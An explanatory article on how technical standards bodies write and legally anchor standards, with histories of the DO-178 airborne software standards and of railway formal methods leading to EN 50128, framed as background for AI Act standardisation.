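# How technical standards bodies adapt to new technologies, and what that implies for AI

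## How a technical standard is written and how it gains legal force

A technical standard is a document in which a committee of interested parties sets out requirements or methods for a product or process. Safety laws depend on standards because the laws usually set only broad duties. A legislature can require that an aircraft's systems work safely, but it will not specify how many tests a flight-control program needs or who must review its code. Engineers settle those details in committee, and officials can then treat a product that meets the standard as complying with the law.

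New technology strains this arrangement because a committee can only specify checks that its members know how to carry out. Software caused this problem in aircraft and trains from about 1980. Machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of a programmer's instructions, is now causing it in those industries and under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Act sets general duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which are those in its listed uses or in certain regulated products, and leaves much of the detail to European standards.

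### The bodies that write standards

In American aviation, two private associations write most of the technical standards. RTCA, which began as the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, publishes DO-178, the standard for airborne software. SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, covers many subjects, including the design of the aircraft systems that run this software. RTCA publishes the software standard jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE (the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment), which calls it ED-12. Staff from the aviation authorities sit on the associations' committees alongside the manufacturers.

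CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, which is responsible for the railway software standards, have countries as members. Each of the 34 countries has one vote in each organisation, through its national standards body or electrotechnical committee. Regulation 1025/2012, the law that governs European standardisation, contrasts this "national representation" with the direct participation that a third body, ETSI, offers in telecommunications (European Union, 2012). A company that wants a say in a CEN standard therefore joins its national body, usually for a fee, and takes part through it.

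The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) do similar work worldwide, and much of what they write becomes European standards. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, report that almost 33% of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's come from IEC. An engineer on an ISO or IEC committee may therefore be drafting a document that later supports a European law.

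### From proposal to publication

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has ordered standards on ten subjects in AI, including how AI systems should keep logs. It did this through a standardisation request, a formal order that lists the standards it wants and the deadline. A national member, an existing committee or a trade association can also propose a European standard. The standards bodies may refuse the Commission's request, but they seldom do, even when they doubt that the deadline is realistic, according to Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) in their guide to the AI Act's standards.

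CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) sets out the procedure described here. The Technical Board, on which every national member has a seat, decides whether to take up the project, and at least five members must commit to taking part. The committee first looks for an ISO or IEC document that would meet the need. Once the project starts, national bodies enter a "standstill", during which they may not publish standards that would conflict with it. This prevents 34 rival texts, but it also means that when a European committee is slow, its members need the Board's permission to publish a national standard in the meantime.

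A working group then writes the draft. National members appoint its experts, who serve in a personal capacity, although the rules advise them to know their country's position so that the draft does not fail later. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts. Pouget and colleagues explain that an employer or other national stakeholder often covers their salary, travel and fees, but that a code of conduct obliges them to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole. Experts may not disclose working drafts.

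When the technical committee above the working group agrees on a text, it goes to public enquiry, during which anyone can comment through a national body and the members cast a first vote. The enquiry lasts 12 weeks and can be extended by four. The committee must then decide how to handle every comment. Pouget and colleagues note that national bodies often want opposite things, and that the experts can look for a compromise, reject a comment and risk a "no" vote from that country, or drop the disputed passage. Dropping the passage can leave a standard that no longer covers everything the Commission asked for.

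The formal vote comes next and lasts eight weeks. If the enquiry vote was positive and the committee accepted no technical changes, it may skip this second vote. Members may approve, disapprove or abstain, but they cannot attach conditions and must give reasons for a "no". After the vote, the text may change only to fix obvious editorial errors or, exceptionally, to avoid publishing a defective standard. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard, normally for sale. Each member has about six months to adopt the identical text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

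The log-keeping standard goes through one more step after publication, in which the Commission checks it against the AI Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. This citation gives legal effect to a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. An annex to the standard shows which legal requirements its clauses cover.

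The responsible committee reviews the standard at least every five years and confirms, revises or withdraws it. If the text came from ISO or IEC, the European bodies leave the review to that organization. When a country finds a safety or health danger that a standard ought to address, a faster procedure allows four months from proposal to finished amendment.

### What consensus means, and who votes

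CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines unanimity as nobody voting against. Consensus is a weaker requirement: general agreement, with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, after an honest attempt to reconcile the arguments. The committee's chair, who has no vote and must set aside any national point of view, judges what counts as "sustained", "substantial" and "important". If consensus proves impossible, a majority of the national members can still send the draft forward, provided the committee records the opposition.

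Only national members vote in the formal vote. Companies take part indirectly, through the position their national body adopts. Trade unions, consumer groups and the Commission can attend committee meetings as observers.

Large countries' votes count for more than small countries' votes in both CEN and CENELEC. A standard passes in CEN if at least 55% of the members voting are in favour and their countries hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71% of the weighted votes, with weights from 29 for the largest countries to 3 for Malta and Iceland.

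When the Commission has requested a standard, CEN counts the votes twice, once for all members and once for the 29 members from the European Economic Area (the EU and its closest partners). CEN's *Voting policy* attributes this extra safeguard to a recent change in EU law. If the 29 approve, the standard passes regardless of how the others vote. If the 29 reject it but the full membership approves, and discussion brings no agreement, the 29 decide by weighted vote. On 2026 population figures, Germany, France and the Netherlands together hold about 37% of the second count, enough to block a harmonised standard that every other country supports.

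### Two routes to legal force

In aviation, an authority can recognise an industry document as an acceptable means of compliance, meaning one way for a manufacturer to show that it has met the authority's rules. The European aviation regulator, EASA, did this for the current software standard in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), and the US Federal Aviation Administration has a closely matching text. A manufacturer can use another method if it gives an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for the product in question. In the same document, EASA adds its own guidance on software that operators load into installed equipment, and requires a detailed justification wherever a developer wants to use simulation in place of review and analysis.

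For ordinary products, EU law sets broad duties called essential requirements. A product that meets a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions about AI standards, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the product falls short. A manufacturer who doesn't follow the standard must show by other means that its product meets the law.

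Both routes are voluntary on paper, but in different senses. An aircraft maker needs the regulator's consent to depart from DO-178C. An AI provider can depart from a harmonised standard without anyone's consent, but it loses the presumption of conformity. For certain high-risk systems, it also can no longer check its own compliance and must pay a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a state, to do so. Gornet and Maxwell conclude that harmonised standards are close to obligatory for companies that want to stay competitive. At a hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, pointed out that a direct reference in EU law can also make a standard mandatory (EESC, *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework*, 2026).

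Aviation and EU product law also differ in who checks the product, and this difference matters more for AI. In aviation, the authority certifies the product whichever method the manufacturer uses, so an official can notice problems the standard doesn't cover. Under EU product law, many manufacturers assess their own products, declare conformity and start selling. In those cases, the standard may be the only detailed check before the product reaches the market.

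### Four kinds of standard

Some standards name the techniques a developer should use, such as a particular style of programming or form of analysis. The railway software standards tend to do this. An inspector can easily check whether a developer has followed such a list, but the list becomes outdated as soon as engineers adopt a method that is not on it.

DO-178C mainly sets objectives. EASA describes the standard's guidance as objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been satisfied. For example, an objective might require tests to cover every stated requirement but let the developer choose the tests. Objectives are more likely than prescribed methods to remain applicable when new methods appear, although an objective can contain a hidden assumption about how people build software.

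A performance standard requires a measurable result. Pouget and colleagues give the example of food safety, where experts can set a maximum lead content in parts per million and a laboratory can test a sample against it. They think standards for the AI Act are unlikely to include similar numerical limits, because AI is too diverse a field and lacks the decades of experience behind such limits.

Management standards set rules for the organisation rather than the product, such as who is responsible, how the company records risks and how it corrects mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management standard for AI. The European Commission declined to rely on it and ordered a new standard, because its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the AI Act requires. Meeting a management standard is, on its own, weak evidence of safety, because a company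 can have excellent procedures and still sell an unsafe product. A single document often mixes the four kinds of standard.

### Speed, capture and adequacy

Speed is one of three tests of how well a standards body has coped with a new technology. It is the time from when an authority or a committee acknowledges in writing that the existing text does not fit to when a manufacturer can rely on the new text. That acknowledgement often comes well before anyone opens a project. In the EU, manufacturers can rely on a standard once it is cited, not when it is published. At the EESC hearing, Jan Rempala of BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, named slow citation as a major problem.

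Developing a European standard takes six years on average, according to the Commission, which hopes to cut this to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). Nearly all of that time must go on drafting, reaching agreement, handling comments and preparing texts. The two votes take only 20 weeks, so shortening them would save little. The Commission's proposal of October 2026 would instead set clearer deadlines, admit other standards organisations where needs are urgent, and clarify when the Commission may adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules for cases where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. The proposal would replace Regulation 1025/2012, which Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) criticises for adapting too little to fast-moving technologies, especially software.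 Parliament and the member states have not yet adopted the proposal.

Regulatory capture means that a rule or rule-maker comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Showing it requires evidence that companies opposed a requirement in one draft and that the requirement was later removed or weakened without a good technical reason. People often infer capture from attendance, which is lopsided. Speakers at the EESC hearing from an environmental group, the trade unions and the European Disability Forum complained of industry's strong presence or of the cost of taking part. But industry also employs most of the people who know how the products work, and a committee full of them may write a strict standard. Evidence of changes to the text is hard to collect when working drafts are confidential. Outsiders can compare the public enquiry draft with the final version, but they usually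 can't see what changed before the enquiry, so failing to find capture at that earlier stage is weak evidence that there was none.

A standard is adequate if a product that complies with it is in fact safe enough. Legal approval does not establish this, because the Commission reviews a harmonised standard by comparing its text with the law, and the law may be vague. The AI Act requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk system be "acceptable" but, as Pouget and colleagues observe, does not specify to whom. A standard could set a number, set a procedure for deciding, or require little more than that a decision be made and documented. The third option could pass a legal review while giving an engineer almost no guidance on when to stop reducing the risk. The best evidence of adequacy is a long record of compliant products in service, with their accidents properly investigated. A new technology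 does not have that record yet, so the committee has to rely on argument and testing.

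## The first airborne software standards, 1980 to 1992

Manufacturers began to put software into airborne systems in the 1970s, at first mostly to do jobs that analogue equipment had done. Engineers were used to arguing that physical parts were safe by running many copies of a pump or a relay, recording how long each one lasted, and estimating how often the whole system would fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, put the usual requirement for life-critical systems at a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours.

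Software does not fit this method, because it does not wear out. A pump fails when a seal perishes, but a program that mishandles a certain input already had that fault when the manufacturer delivered it. Butler and Finelli, who both worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, accept that "software reliability" is in one sense meaningless, because a program either matches its specification or doesn't. But the inputs come from weather, sensors and pilots in an order nobody can predict, so it is a matter of chance when a faulty program receives the input that exposes the fault. A program in service therefore has a failure rate, which testing could in principle measure.

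### Why testing could not settle the question

The difficulty is the amount of testing required. If a program fails at a constant rate of r failures per hour, its chance of running T hours without a failure is e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a program with rate r would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives T = ln 20 / r, or about 3/r. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, that is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines running in parallel would still need 340 years. If the programmers change the code during that time, it is strictly speaking a new program, and the test has to start again.

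Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion by a slightly different calculation. They calculate that if a system just meets a target failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, a tester should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that a test can rarely include more than ten copies.

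They then examine two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the bugs already fixed. A program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and a curve fitted to the early fixes predicts the rate after later ones. Butler and Finelli fitted such curves to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If the curve held, it would reach the required rate after 23 fixes. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding just the last bug that must be fixed to reach that rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

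The other shortcut comes from hardware, where designers install redundant units and count on them not to fail together. For software, separate teams could write three versions of a program, and the system could take a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But different programmers may well make mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Better teams might produce fewer, but Butler and Finelli point out that nobody could confirm this at the low failure rates aviation requires, because observing such a rare joint failure takes as long as the test that the voting was supposed to avoid.

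Their argument leaves an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they run in service. If a system receives one input a day in service and testers can run it at ten inputs a second, they could reach the target in about 16 months. Flight-control software already takes ten or more inputs a second in service, so testing it at that rate would save no time.

### From DO-178 to DO-178B

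RTCA set up Special Committee 145, "Digital Avionics Software", in May 1980. Watrous (2005), who was RTCA's president, recalls in *Software Specs* that regulators by then clearly needed guidance that industry accepted. In Europe, EUROCAE's Working Group 12 had started earlier and had a document ready to publish by October 1980, but EUROCAE held it back and joined RTCA in writing a common text. RTCA published this as DO-178 in January 1982, 20 months after forming the committee, and EUROCAE published it as ED-12 shortly afterwards. These dates come from the history in DO-178B, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (RTCA, 1992).

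*Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (Elliott, 2011), a set of slides by a Boeing engineer, describes the first version as a collection of best practices whose intent applicants were supposed to meet. That version linked software checks to the US Federal Aviation Regulations, which gave companies and officials a common starting point. But it set no specific objectives and did not discuss the software process, and applicants could not tell which documents an authority would want to see.

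RTCA's executive committee ordered a revision of DO-178 early in 1983, a year after its publication, to reflect experience from the first certifications. Special Committee 152 produced the revision, DO-178A, in 1985. It covered the development process and its documentation much more rigorously than DO-178 had. Accounts differ on whether it also introduced the grading of software by the harm it could do. Elliott finds three tiers (critical, essential and non-essential) already in DO-178, while Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools, says DO-178A introduced them.

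DO-178A added rigour, but applicants and authorities still disagreed about how to comply with it. According to Elliott, many companies new to avionics software did not understand how to satisfy the standard, and entire projects failed because the applicant and the authority had different ideas of what compliance meant. Practice also varied widely between regions. Even so, RTCA reports that authorities worldwide came to use DO-178A or its European equivalent as their main source for judging software.

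Early in 1989 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) formally asked for another revision. According to RTCA, it did so because software technology had advanced in ways the previous committee did not foresee, and because people were interpreting some crucial passages differently. A small group from the FAA, the airlines, the pilots' union, business aviation and the avionics company ARINC looked at the problems and agreed that a new committee should tackle them. RTCA formed Special Committee 167 that autumn. Its instructions listed eleven areas to address, including the adequacy of the existing levels, the criteria for software tools, and the treatment of software written for earlier products. Working Group 12 reconvened to work alongside it.

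DO-178B, a complete rewrite, appeared on 1 December 1992. It took about three years to draft, or nearly four counting from the FAA's request. The FAA recognised it as an acceptable means of compliance in Advisory Circular 20-115B. Earlier editions of the circular had covered DO-178 and DO-178A.

RTCA's history does not name the members of the first two committees, but it lists more than 250 people for the third. Roger Seeman of Boeing chaired the American side and Daniel Hawkes of the UK Civil Aviation Authority chaired the European side. An FAA official and an engineer from the French manufacturer Aerospatiale served as secretaries. Most members worked for makers of aircraft, engines or avionics, and about two dozen worked for the FAA. Members also included some of the people who knew most about the limits of testing: Nancy Leveson, who worked on the 27-version experiment; Bev Littlewood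 of the Centre for Software Reliability; and George Finelli, who helped run the working group on verification.

### What DO-178B requires

Engineers first assess the safety of the whole aircraft system, a step outside the standard itself. They ask what would happen to the aircraft and the people in it if a function stopped working or gave a wrong output. Each piece of software then gets a level from A to E, based on the worst failure condition it could contribute to. The examples in the table below come from *What is DO-178B?*, an introduction by AdaCore, another supplier of software tools.

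| Level | Worst effect of a software error | Example | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | Fly-by-wire controls | 66 | Every statement and decision, plus the separate effect of each condition |
| B | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Fuel management | 65 | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
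| C | Significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew | Communication between pilot and controller | 57 | Every statement |
| D | Slight loss of safety margin; some inconvenience | Flight data recorder | 28 | No set amount |
| E | None | Entertainment system | 0 | No set amount |

The increase from 28 objectives at level D to 57 at level C comes largely from checks on the detailed design and the source code, which level D mostly does not require. Level A has only one more objective than level B, the coverage test explained below, but it requires independent checking of more of the work.

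A designer can sometimes avoid the higher levels by changing the system. When a wrong output from a function would be dangerous but losing the function would only be inconvenient, the designer can add a separate monitor to detect the wrong output. The function can then drop to the level appropriate to losing it, while the monitor takes the higher level. Partitioning, which prevents one piece of software from interfering with another, can also let each piece have its own level.

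Most of the objectives concern a chain of documents that runs from the aircraft's needs to the code. Engineers turn the system requirements into high-level software requirements, and then into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without further information. At each step they record which item came from which. With this record, called traceability, they can find requirements that the programmers failed to implement and code that no requirement calls for. Developers sometimes discover during design that they need a requirement that doesn't come from any earlier one. They must report it to the safety engineers, who check whether it creates a new hazard.

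Independent verification means that someone other than an item's developer checks it, although a tool can take that person's place. RTCA also expects quality assurance staff to have the authority to ensure that problems are corrected. Leslie Johnson, in a practitioner's discussion of the standard, explains that every document, review, analysis and test needs evidence that somebody examined it for accuracy and completeness, usually an archived checklist.

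A software tool needs its own approval, called qualification, when it replaces or reduces a step in the process and nobody checks its output. The work required depends on the damage the tool could do. A program that generates flight code could insert an error into the aircraft's software, so its makers must normally develop it as carefully as the code it produces. A program that only looks for errors might miss one but cannot create one, so its user need only show that it works as described under normal conditions. In both cases, RTCA limits qualification to deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. Approval for one system does not automatically carry over to the next.

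### Modified condition/decision coverage

Under DO-178B, engineers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. A gap may mean that a test is missing, that a requirement is missing, or that the code shouldn't be there. At level A, they measure modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

A condition is a single true-or-false expression, and a decision combines conditions with words such as "and" and "or". MC/DC requires tests in which every condition and every decision takes both values. The tests must also show that each condition can change the decision while the other conditions stay fixed.

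Take the decision "A and (B or C)". It might control thrust reversers, which should open only if the pilot has pulled the lever (A) and weight is resting on either the left wheels (B) or the right wheels (C). Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
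| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes, so this pair isolates the effect of A. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but eleven well-chosen tests can be enough.

At level B, tests 1 and 2 would be enough, since the decision comes out true once and false once. Suppose the programmer has made the program read "no weight" from the right-hand sensor as "weight", and the reverse. The faulty program still passes tests 1 and 2. It fails test 3 because the reversers open when the pilot pulls the lever in flight, with no weight on any wheel.

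MC/DC cannot detect a requirement that the programmer left out of the code. If the programmer had forgotten the right wheels, the code would contain only "A and B". Tests 1, 2 and 3 would then achieve full coverage, and the program would pass all of them. Only a test written from the requirement about the right wheels would reveal the omission. For this reason RTCA puts requirements-based testing first and treats coverage as a supplement.

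Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report a survey in which many developers called the rule difficult to follow and its cost exorbitant. They attribute some of the difficulty to a lack of information on the subject. More than eight years after DO-178B came out, specialists from NASA, the FAA, Boeing and Rockwell Collins were still explaining the measure to practitioners in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001). Elliott argues that MC/DC conflicts with DO-178B's supposed principle of setting objectives and leaving the methods open, because MC/DC is itself a method and no alternative to it is feasible.

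### Process evidence in place of a failure rate

The committee wanted the standard to set a numerical limit on the probability of software errors, and it examined the existing methods for estimating how many errors remain after verification. It gave up because, as RTCA explains, none of these methods gave results trustworthy enough for that purpose. DO-178B therefore contains no error rates, and RTCA warns that a software level does not imply one. An engineer adding up the probabilities of hardware failures cannot include a figure for "level A software".

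Regulators and industry settled on a compromise. Regulators accept evidence of a disciplined process in place of the measured failure rate they would prefer, and they ask for more evidence as the possible harm increases. This gives manufacturers a target they can meet and regulators records they can inspect. But a manufacturer can carry out every step and still leave a fatal error in the code, and nobody can calculate how likely that is.

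Butler and Finelli thought aviation could either relax its reliability requirements to a level that tests can confirm or stop expecting experiments to confirm them, and they found neither option appealing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". However, Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require measurement, and a developer who merely follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

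DO-178B allows limited use of evidence about the product itself. A company may ask for some credit for software that has already run well in service. It must show that the old and new uses are alike, that it recorded problems reliably, and that it controlled any changes to the code. It must also propose an acceptable error rate. Such a record can support only a modest claim. By the 3/r rule, a million hours without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three per million hours.

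### The dispute over why it works

Critics object that nobody has shown how the objectives produce safety. John Rushby (2016), a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, said in a talk, "We don't really know why DO-178B worked". He argued that this makes it hard to predict what will happen when the surrounding conditions change.

In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway accept that aviation software has an excellent safety record but doubt that the record proves much about the standard. Careful developers might have produced safe software without it. Very rare failures show up in statistics only after a great deal of flying, and both the text of the standard and the strictness of assessors have varied over the years. A standard might also suit the simpler systems of the past better than newer ones. In their view, relying on the standard without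 knowing whether it works amounts to an experiment, which is unplanned unless someone collects the right data.

Defenders can answer that whether the standard works depends on what "works" means, and Graydon and Holloway describe several possibilities. The objectives may act as a series of filters, each catching some errors that the others miss. They may guard against particular mistakes that caused trouble in the past. The standard may teach good practice, or keep out companies that are incapable of it. It may also give officials leverage, because an assessor who dislikes a design can withhold approval until the company improves it, even if the written objectives are imperfect. These explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once. But if the benefit comes mainly from skilled assessors with the power to refuse approval, another industry could copy the text and gain very little.

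Holloway and Graydon (2018) give the most thorough answer in *Explicate ’78*, a study for the FAA. They set out to write down the argument implicit in the standard, working from DO-178C, the 2011 successor that updated DO-178B without rewriting it. They kept to the committee's wording, speculated as little as possible, and did not judge the argument until they had reconstructed it, to avoid inventing a better one than the committee's own.

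The main argument at level D is that the software does its job at an acceptable level of safety because the high-level requirements correctly develop what the aircraft system needs from its software, and the finished code satisfies those requirements. A second argument supports confidence in the first, based on adequate planning, verification, control of versions and changes, quality assurance, and contact with the authority. Levels C and B add further checks, and everything level A adds to level B is meant to support confidence in the main argument.

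The reconstruction addresses a common criticism, that the standard confuses correct software with safe software. The two can differ, because a program can correctly implement a dangerous requirement. Holloway and Graydon argue that inferring safety from correctness is sound in aviation because a separate safety process supplies the requirements and examines any that the developers add. If those requirements cover everything that safety demands, software that meets them is safe enough. If the requirements are wrong, the inference fails, and DO-178 only helps a company implement those wrong requirements correctly. They warn that adopting the standard alone would poorly serve an industry where software developers write their own requirements.

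Graydon and Holloway's answer to Rushby's question is mostly negative. They looked for reasons why each group of objectives should be enough to support its conclusion, but in many places neither the standard nor its official supporting material gave any. They had to fill those gaps with trivial statements that meeting the objectives is sufficient. When the DO-178C committee tried to write a full rationale, its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but could agree on few of the specific reasons. They disagreed even more about why an objective applies at one level and not at another. Graydon and Holloway consider this ignorance dangerous in practice because an apparently harmless change in how engineers work could disrupt whatever has been keeping the software safe.

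## Railway software standards, from national rules to EN 50657, 1985 to 2017

Railway engineers could argue that equipment was safe without estimating how often it would fail, because they designed signalling so that trains stopped when something broke. The interlocking, for example, keeps a signal at red until the points ahead are locked in position and the route is not reserved for another train. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) dates the first mechanical interlockings to 1843 and the first relay interlockings to 1929.

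A signalling relay is a switch that an electric current holds closed. If a wire breaks or the power fails, gravity pulls the switch open and the signal goes to red. To detect trains, engineers ran a current through the rails of each section to hold a relay closed. A train's axles short-circuited the rails, which opened the relay. A broken rail had the same effect, so the section appeared occupied and the next train stopped. An engineer could check such a circuit one fault at a time to confirm that each fault led to a red signal.

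Each country had its own rules for approving signalling equipment. German suppliers followed Mü 8004, a rulebook that began at the Federal Railway's central office in Munich. Britain's national railway, London Underground and the suppliers' association jointly issued RIA 23, a specification for signalling software, in 1991. A company that wanted to sell the same interlocking in both countries had to make its safety case twice.

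### Why processors broke the argument

Computers began to replace relays in interlockings in 1978. Relays were designed so that gravity would return them to a safe position if they lost power, but a faulty memory cell can turn a stored "red" into "green" as easily as the reverse. Designers therefore used several processors and compared their outputs. Britain's first computer interlocking, which entered service at Leamington Spa in 1985, had three processors and acted on an output only if at least two of them matched. But all three ran the same program, so a programming mistake would have produced the same wrong output in each.

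No one could check a program one fault at a time either. A relay has a few known ways to fail, but a program can contain any mistake a programmer can make. Testing every case was also impossible, since just 40 yes-or-no inputs have more than a trillion combinations, even before counting the different orders in which they can arrive.

### Proof on RER line A

The Paris transport operator, RATP, met this problem on RER line A, a busy suburban railway. To cut the interval between trains from two and a half minutes to two, it needed SACEM, a system that monitors each train's speed and applies the brakes if the driver goes too fast. SACEM entered service in 1989 and was the first French signalling system in which software played a major part in safety.

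Bonvoisin recounts in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (2016) that trials on the line revealed unsafe behaviour after validation had ended. RATP then turned to formal methods, which use mathematics to specify software and prove that the code meets the specification. A few experts, working without any tool, found and fixed safety bugs that the tests had missed.

They used a technique that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had published in 1969. The engineer writes a precondition, which must hold when a piece of code starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends, then proves that the postcondition always follows if the precondition is met. For example, a routine might calculate how fast a train may go with d metres left to stop. If the brakes slow the train by one metre per second every second, it can stop in time if its speed v satisfies v² ≤ 2d. With 200 metres left, it may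 travel at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. A proof shows that the routine is correct for every value of d, whereas a tester can check only a few thousand values.

But the postcondition can itself be wrong. Brakes slow a train less on a downhill stretch, so a routine proved correct against this formula would let the train go too fast there. The authorities approving SACEM asked the team to verify the postconditions as well as the code. To do so, the team went back and wrote a formal specification of the safety-critical modules in a new notation called B. Its inventor, Jean-Raymond Abrial, was one of the experts on the project.

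Bonvoisin, who ran RATP's reliability and safety department, reports that nobody had detected any unsafe behaviour in SACEM after 26 years of operation. This is a good record, but it cannot confirm the failure rates that railways require. By the 3/r rule, a hundred trains running day and night for 26 years without a dangerous failure would give 95% confidence in a rate below about 1.3 per 10 million hours. The strictest railway grade requires a rate more than ten times lower.

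### The B method and Métro line 14

In the B method, proof begins before the code is written, whereas on SACEM it came afterwards. Engineers first write a short mathematical description of what the software must do, including invariants (conditions that must always hold, such as two trains never occupying the same stretch of track). They then rewrite the description in steps, each closer to executable code. At every step, a tool generates "proof obligations", the statements that someone must prove to show that the software preserves the invariants and that the new version does only what the previous one allowed.

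In 1993 RATP paid to turn the experimental tools into an industrial product, Atelier B. *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software* (Valancogne, 2012) adds that the national railway SNCF and the research institute INRETS also invested heavily in the method. In 1995 RATP required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use B for the train protection software of line 14, then called Météor. The line opened in 1998 with no drivers to correct software errors.

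The proof covered the functions that locate trains, supervise their speed, authorise them to move and apply the brakes, as well as the connections to the interlocking and the platform doors. Ter Beek and colleagues report that the model ran to more than 115,000 lines of B and produced 27,800 proof obligations. The tool proved all but 8.1% of these automatically, leaving about 2,250 for people to prove. Another program then translated the B model into Ada, a conventional programming language. For the safety-critical part, the developers did not test individual components, only whether the components worked together and whether the whole system behaved correctly. According to Bonvoisin, the software had never needed to be modified by 2016.

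The method also became less laborious. The model for a later driverless shuttle at Roissy airport had 183,000 lines and 43,610 proof obligations, but engineers had to prove only 3.3% of them by hand, about 1,440. The Siemens team that used B for the Canarsie line of the New York subway assessed its own work and concluded that the total cost, including certification, was lower than with conventional development. For railways generally, *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites a European project's projection that the benefits of formal methods would be about five times their cost.

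A proof in B shows that the code matches its specification, but the specification itself may be inadequate. Ter Beek and colleagues give the example of Alstom's URBALIS 400, a train control system used on metro lines. Its developers had used B in this way, but that could not guarantee that the specified algorithm kept trains safe, so a later team had to build a second model linking the trains' actual positions to the protected zones that the software calculated.

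B spread little outside railways. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) lists objections that B's proponents heard, including "we do not recruit PhD" and the remark that trains run in one dimension while planes fly in three. It attributes the method's success in railways largely to SACEM's difficult development and RATP's decision to promote B. RATP, a customer with technical expertise, money and the power to set contract terms, had put proof into use before any European committee required or recommended it.

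### EN 50128 and its debt to IEC 61508

Ter Beek and colleagues describe a wider change in the same period, from protected markets of national railways and national manufacturers to an open market based on international standards. CENELEC gave the software part of the standards work to subcommittee SC 9XA, which covers railway communication, signalling and processing systems. It sits under TC 9X, the committee for electrical and electronic applications in railways.

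SC 9XA could draw on a general standard for electronic safety systems in any industry, which the IEC was then preparing and published in parts between 1998 and 2000 as IEC 61508. A lecture slide, *Safety Standards’ Recomendations*, shows that the draft, then numbered IEC 1508, already had four safety integrity levels (SILs) and "highly recommended" formal proof at SIL 4. Both features appear in the railway standard. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Railway standards*, an entry in a French technical encyclopaedia, describes the CENELEC family as a variation on IEC 61508 that took account of successful projects such as SACEM and Météor.

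*Software is infrastructure* explains more simply that formal methods became part of the standards because B worked so well on railways. The slide suggests that this is only partly right, because the general draft already contained the recommendation. The Paris projects probably made the recommendation easier for a railway committee to keep.

CENELEC's members approved the first edition of EN 50128 (*Railway applications*, 2001) on 1 November 2000. It came out the following March, 12 years after SACEM entered service, and countries had until November 2003 to withdraw conflicting national standards. The foreword does not give the date drafting began, so it is hard to judge how quickly the committee worked.

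The foreword names only the subcommittee, whereas DO-178B lists its committee's members. Suppliers, operators and safety authorities could all take part through their national committees, but the foreword does not record how much each contributed to the wording. Their influence is easier to see in the Paris projects. RATP chose and paid for the method, Matra and Alstom applied it, and the approving authorities insisted on the extra check of SACEM's postconditions.

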